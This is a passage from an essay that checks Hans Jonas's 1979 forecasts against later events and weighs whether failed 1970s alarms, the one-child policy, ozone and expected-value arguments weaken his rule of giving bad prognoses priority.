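Jonas's forecasts are harder to prove wrong than those in *The Limits to Growth*, because he gave few figures and no date for a collapse. His main predictions can still be checked against events since 1979.

| What Jonas expected | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Population levels off at two or three times 4.2 billion after one or two generations | About 8.3 billion in 2026 and still growing; the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion | Right about the size, too early about the levelling off |
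| Farmers need ever more fertiliser just to maintain the existing diet | Fertiliser use has grown, but so has food per person | Right about fertiliser, too gloomy about food |
| Burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and could melt polar ice and flood large areas | Carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to 424 in 2024, a year about 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th century; the ice sheets are shrinking | Right about warming; the great floods have not come |
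| Sun, wind and similar sources help but cannot meet the whole demand | Renewables supply around 17% of the world's energy, by Warm's figure | Right so far, doubtful as a lasting limit |
| Minerals are practically inexhaustible, but energy limits their extraction | No general shortage of minerals | Plausible, still untested |
| Waste heat sets the final limit | About 0.04 watts per square metre | Sound physics, but remote |

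Jonas's warning about the greenhouse effect has held up best, though *The Limits to Growth* had given a more exact one seven years earlier. As eoinaldo points out, it forecast 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was 370. But Jonas did better than the report's standard run in expecting side effects, rather than resource depletion, to stop growth. Herrington writes that Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the report, came to a similar view in 2000, after fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

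Jonas's view of minerals has also held up well. Turner made nearly the same assumption when he left metals out of his resource estimates and counted only fuels. No one has yet had to extract metals from ordinary rock, where they are extremely dilute, but he added that doing so would take prohibitive amounts of energy, water and materials.

Jonas was right about how renewables would fare in the following decades but probably wrong about the reason. Warm notes that they have mostly added to fossil fuels and replaced very little. Sunlight is not in short supply, since the planet absorbs about 240 watts of it per square metre, in total some 6,000 times as much power as people use. Cost, storage, land and materials limit solar power, and people can do something about all of these.

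The waste-heat argument is the one that Jonas left without numbers. The world used about 590 exajoules of energy in 2024, by the Energy Institute's count. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is just under 19 terawatts, or about 20 in round figures. The Earth's surface measures 510 trillion square metres, so

20 trillion watts / 510 trillion square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre.

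The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the main greenhouse gases people have added had a warming effect of about 3.3 watts per square metre in 2019. That is more than eighty times as much.

Jonas was thinking of a larger and richer population. If ten billion people each used as much energy as an American does today, about 9 kilowatts, waste heat would come to 0.18 watts per square metre, still only about a twentieth of the greenhouse figure. Energy use would have to grow by 2% a year for some 220 years for waste heat to match that figure. The report also warned that "thermal pollution" might affect the climate once it reached an appreciable fraction of the energy absorbed from the sun, a fraction that is now one part in 6,000.

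Waste heat also escapes to space fairly quickly, while much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel traps heat for centuries. If fusion, which worried Jonas, replaced fossil fuels tomorrow, the world would give off about as much waste heat as it does now but would stop adding the carbon dioxide that causes most of the warming.

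## Whether the record weakens Jonas's rule

Many of the disasters forecast in the 1970s have not happened. Whether this counts against Jonas's rule of giving bad forecasts priority over good ones depends on how much harm false alarms do and why the disasters did not happen.

### The cost of false alarms

A society that acts on every alarm takes many precautions it did not need. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, because each one carries risks. A government that bans nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and one that bans genetically modified crops may leave people hungrier. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the risks that come readily to mind and overlook the rest.

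In his 1987 acceptance speech for the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, Jonas admitted that he did not know how rich countries could consume less without causing another disaster, such as mass unemployment. He left it to economists to find a way to avoid both disasters. The speech is printed with Spaemann's *Laudatio* (1987), the philosopher Robert Spaemann's address in Jonas's honour.

Jonas has a partial answer to Sunstein. His rule covers only threats to humanity's existence or essence, and mass unemployment, though terrible, is something humanity survives. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes. But the rule gives clear guidance only when one option carries such a threat, and none when both do. For example, Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic dangers, but reactors also replace coal, whose carbon dioxide he feared too.

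China's one-child policy shows how much harm people can do by acting on a forecast. The anthropologist Greenhalgh (2003) traces its core ideas to Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's work of the early 1970s. Song Jian, who brought these ideas to China's leaders, was a Soviet-trained missile scientist. He owed his rise to the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), a report from *Science*. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club's work between 1978 and 1980. He projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, and persuaded the leadership that the only solution was to limit nearly every couple to one child.

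In 1983, Chinese doctors performed about 14 million abortions and 20 million sterilisations, many of them coerced. Many parents wanted their one child to be a boy, and by 2004 about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government ended the one-child limit in 2016. Before the policy took effect, the number of children per woman had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three in 1979.

The science writer Matt Ridley oversimplifies when he blames the Club of Rome for helping to spark all this and complains that it has never acknowledged its part. The Chinese state had claimed a say in childbearing since the 1950s and was enforcing birth limits by the early 1970s, as White points out in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*. Song's projections gave an existing practice a much stricter target and the authority of science. Meadows and colleagues had modelled couples who wanted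 two children and did not propose compulsion.

Song also broke with Jonas's approach by presenting his projection as a firm result, whereas Jonas started by admitting that nobody can forecast such things reliably. Anyone following Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis would also have had to consider the worst that compulsory birth limits could do.

Jonas's own writing gives his critics some support. In chapter 5 he cites China's apparent success in managing its population as a telling example of what communist regimes can achieve. He wrote this before the one-child policy but after China had begun enforcing birth limits. In the 1987 speech he still expected poor countries to limit births as their contribution to the purpose of development aid. But chapter 5 also contains a good warning against what happened in China. A centralised state, Jonas writes, can carry out a correct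 decision everywhere more effectively, but its rulers' mistakes are just as far-reaching, and people lower down have little room to improvise a remedy.

### The charge of authoritarianism

Several critics have called Jonas an authoritarian because of his remarks on the advantages of dictatorship. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) discusses two of these critics. Richard Wolin drew attention to the passages on a benevolent tyranny, which most readers had neglected. Kerry Whiteside argued that authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's reasoning, because if most people cannot understand the science and will not change their habits willingly, someone has to force them to. Whiteside also accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism.

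Dinneen answers that Jonas did examine real communist states and their failings. He reads the passages on tyranny as another use of the heuristics of fear, showing readers what they will have to put up with later if they do not restrain themselves now. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, likewise thinks Jonas raised the idea of an ecological tyranny only to say that people must avoid it.

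Jonas explained himself in much the same way in 1987. He complained that people had taken his "spectre of tyranny" for a recommendation when he had meant it as a warning. Extreme situations leave no time for the slow procedures of democracy, he argued, so people must not let things go that far. His proposed remedies were mild. He hoped that well-informed experts would educate the public, and he suggested constitutional rules requiring special legislation, long moratoria and qualified majorities for new technologies with possibly irreversible effects.

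This is convincing about what Jonas believed in 1987. The 1979 book is harder to read as only a warning, because in it Jonas also states that only an elite can take on moral and intellectual responsibility for the future, and he discusses misleading the masses without much alarm. Whatever he intended, his critics have found a real weakness in the rule. It sets no limit on the means of preventing a disaster, and almost any means can seem justified if the disaster is bad enough.

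### Warnings that people heeded

Jonas expected people to mock alarmists when things did not turn out as badly as they had warned. He thought this unjust and wrote, in a line Dinneen quotes, that "to have been wrong may be their merit," because a prophecy of doom is meant to prevent what it foretells.

A warning that proves false because people acted on it is a self-defeating prophecy. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed the idea in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "For an enlightened doomsaying"). Dupuy thinks that people fail to prevent disasters mainly because they do not believe a disaster will come, even when they know it may. He therefore proposes that they regard the disaster as their fixed future and act on that basis. His model is the biblical prophet Jonah, who announced the fall of Nineveh and was angry when the city repented and God spared it.

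This is paradoxical, because if people succeed in preventing the disaster, it was never their future, and they had no reason to believe in it. Dupuy responds by keeping a small chance that prevention will fail. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks keeps the peace because a war could still start by accident.

Anyone can use Jonas's remark to excuse any failed forecast. To show that a warning worked, one needs evidence that people acted on it, that their actions changed whatever was causing the harm, and that the harm would otherwise have occurred.

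The ozone case meets all these conditions. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out almost entirely. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has been falling since. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. Their model could be wrong in detail, but the chemistry is well established and the damage had already begun when governments acted.

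Metals are a different case, because their prices fell in the 1980s without any treaty restricting their use or any government adopting zero growth. *Environmental alarmism* (Mihailov and Sakelarieva, 2016) discusses mercury, the favourite example of the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg. Its price rose by 500% in the twenty years before *The Limits to Growth*. Manufacturers then found substitutes in batteries, dental fillings and thermometers, and by 2000 consumption had fallen by 98% and the price by 90%.

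Governments were also restricting mercury as a poison, so it is not an ideal example. For most metals, though, high prices were enough to make companies look for new ore and substitutes, and they would have done so without the Club of Rome. When Dennis Meadows replied to Lomborg in 2012, he said that the report had never predicted that any resource would run out by 2000, and did not claim that its warning had worked.

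Some cases fall in between, including one that Jonas chose himself. In 1987 he said that the Chernobyl accident and the dying of the forests had done more to open people's eyes than any amount of preaching. German scientists had blamed acid rain for the trees' poor health, and in 1981 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that the first large forests would die within five years, but they were still standing in 1986. West Germany had ordered its power stations in 1983 to remove sulphur from their smoke, but many had no filters until the late 1980s, too late to explain the forests' survival to 1986. Ulrich's five-year forecast was therefore a false alarm, though it is much harder to tell whether the forests would have died later without the filters.

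A self-defeating prophecy also requires frightened people to do something useful. In her 2022 talk *Prophecy, Ecology, and Future Studies*, Florence Leray argues that fear can paralyse them instead, because they repress a reality they find too distressing. She points out that one in five French people still does not believe in global warming. That figure does not show that fear causes the disbelief, but her objection is fair, since Jonas gives no evidence that deliberate fear leads to sensible action.

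### When one true warning pays for the rest

Suppose only one warning in twenty is true and each precaution costs $1 billion. Acting on all twenty costs $20 billion. If the one real disaster would have cost $100 billion, society comes out $80 billion ahead despite nineteen false alarms. At this rate of true warnings, acting on every warning pays if the loss averted is more than twenty times the cost of one precaution.

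False alarms weaken the case for acting on the next warning, but only gradually. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate. Someone who starts with no idea how often warnings of a certain kind come true, and then sees n false alarms and no true one, should put the chance that the next is true at 1/(n + 2). After 18 false alarms the chance is one in 20, so the potential loss has to be 20 times what people give up by taking the precaution. After 98 it is one in 100, so the potential loss has to be 100 times what they give up. The loss from the end of humanity could easily be that large.

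The last half-century is also too short to reveal much about the gravest risks. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out in any given century, it would still survive fifty years about 95 times in 100. And nobody would be alive to look back on a correct warning of extinction, so the record of such warnings could only contain false alarms. Neither point applies to Ehrlich's famines, because he expected them within a decade and people would have survived to record them.

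Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop paper, gives an everyday example of the same reasoning. A homeowner has two advisers. One puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000, the other at one in 1,000, and the owner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right. Insurance costs $200 a year, and the payment after a fire would be worth $500,000 to the owner. On the first adviser's figure, the cover is worth only $50 a year. Weighing both gives

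(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230,

so the owner should insure, against the advice of the more credible adviser. Rendall concludes that working out which theory is most likely to be true does not settle what to do. A doctor has the same reason to avoid a drug that will probably cure a patient's acne but has a 10% chance of killing the patient.

Rendall thinks this supports Jonas's rule, but only if the loss is finite. Any chance of Pascal's infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing in God. Going out for the hamburger therefore has infinite expected value too, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

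An infinite disaster leads to the same deadlock. Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), imagines that cuts in greenhouse gas emissions bring on a worldwide depression, which brings militarist governments to power, which start a nuclear war. The story is improbable but possible. Let L be the loss from a disaster, C the cost of a precaution, p the chance of disaster that the precaution removes, and r the chance that it causes an equally bad disaster itself. Acting pays when

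(p − r) × L > C.

If L is infinite, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so we cannot compare them. If L is enormous but finite, the choice depends on whether p is greater than r. Rendall judges that high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to impoverish the world permanently, so the argument favours the cuts.

Jonas would not have liked this defence, because it turns his absolute prohibition into a matter of degree. Rendall tries to keep some of the strictness by proposing that people rule out apocalyptic gambles altogether. He argues that they will do better in the long run with a firm rule than with case-by-case calculations, which tempt them to take such risks lightly. To avoid paralysis, he would apply the rule only to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change. Nordhaus, who had attacked Forrester's model in 1973, warned decades later that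 attaching infinite weight to such dangers could justify preventive wars against remote threats.

### Which warnings deserve weight

Rendall's argument still requires some idea of how likely a disaster is, and Jonas offers little help with this. He asks for well-founded fears rather than phobias but gives no test for telling them apart.

Manson divides precautionary principles into three parts: a condition about the damage, a condition about how much people must know, and a remedy. Jonas is clear about the damage and the remedy but leaves the knowledge condition vague. The story about emissions cuts and nuclear war shows that mere possibility is too weak a condition, because every remedy might also end in disaster.

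Spaemann, in praising Jonas, wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that where large and irreversible damage threatens, people must show that an activity is harmless before they go ahead. This does not help, since nobody can prove that anything, including a precaution, is entirely harmless. Stephen Haller's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2002) treats warnings of global catastrophe as wagers, to be judged by how likely the warning is to be true and by the consequences of being wrong either way. On that approach, a doubtful model may justify a precaution that requires little sacrifice but not a ruinous one.

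Rendall's own standard is the most usable. He looks for a well-understood mechanism that could cause the disaster, and for evidence that going ahead is more dangerous than holding back. The greenhouse effect met this standard even in 1979, because physicists had understood it since the 19th century and scientists had been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958. World3's collapse from depletion met it less well, because the mechanism was plausible but had hardly begun to operate. The failed forecasts matter a good deal by this standard, since they show which forecasting methods deserve trust.

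The worst climate scenarios have also changed as the evidence has improved. Leray recalls that in 2019 French laboratories warned of 7°C of warming by 2100 if economies grew fast on fossil fuels, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the worst case to about 4°C in 2021. Both estimates assumed much the same emissions, but the panel had concluded that the climate was less sensitive to them than the hottest models implied. The researchers who design scenarios for the panel's next report have since judged those emissions implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario assumed.

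A government deciding how much to spend on sea walls, or whether to risk cooling the planet artificially, needs to know whether the realistic worst case is 4°C or 7°C of warming. That is true even though both would be terrible, and Leray calls them equally terrifying. If Jonas's rule meant always planning for the worst published figure, better science showing that figure was too high could never change the plan.

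### Where the views part

People who disagree about whether the record weakens Jonas's rule mostly disagree about whether probability matters. Jonas thought that a well-founded possibility of certain kinds of disaster is enough to justify precaution. If so, a long run of false alarms is irrelevant as long as the next warning is well founded. Rendall and Haller treat the record as evidence like any other, so it can defeat the case for an expensive precaution but has little effect on the case for a cheap one.

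Precautions also differ in whether people can recover what they give up. Jonas assumed that they mostly can, since he argued for being careful at the start because people could still turn back. A parliament can lift a moratorium, and chemical companies soon found substitutes for CFCs. But China could not undo the sterilisations when it dropped the one-child limit. When a precaution is also irreversible, Jonas's argument for caution applies to it as well as to the danger it is meant to prevent.

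The hardest disagreement to settle is whether a disaster was prevented or was never coming. For ozone the answer is fairly clear, because scientists can calculate what the extra chlorine would have done. The old high-emissions scenario is harder to judge. It assumed an enormous growth in coal that might never have happened, but governments also spent heavily on wind and solar power, partly because scientists had frightened them, and this helped make both cheap. Forecasts are now lower partly because the old scenario was exaggerated and partly because of the warning, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two effects.
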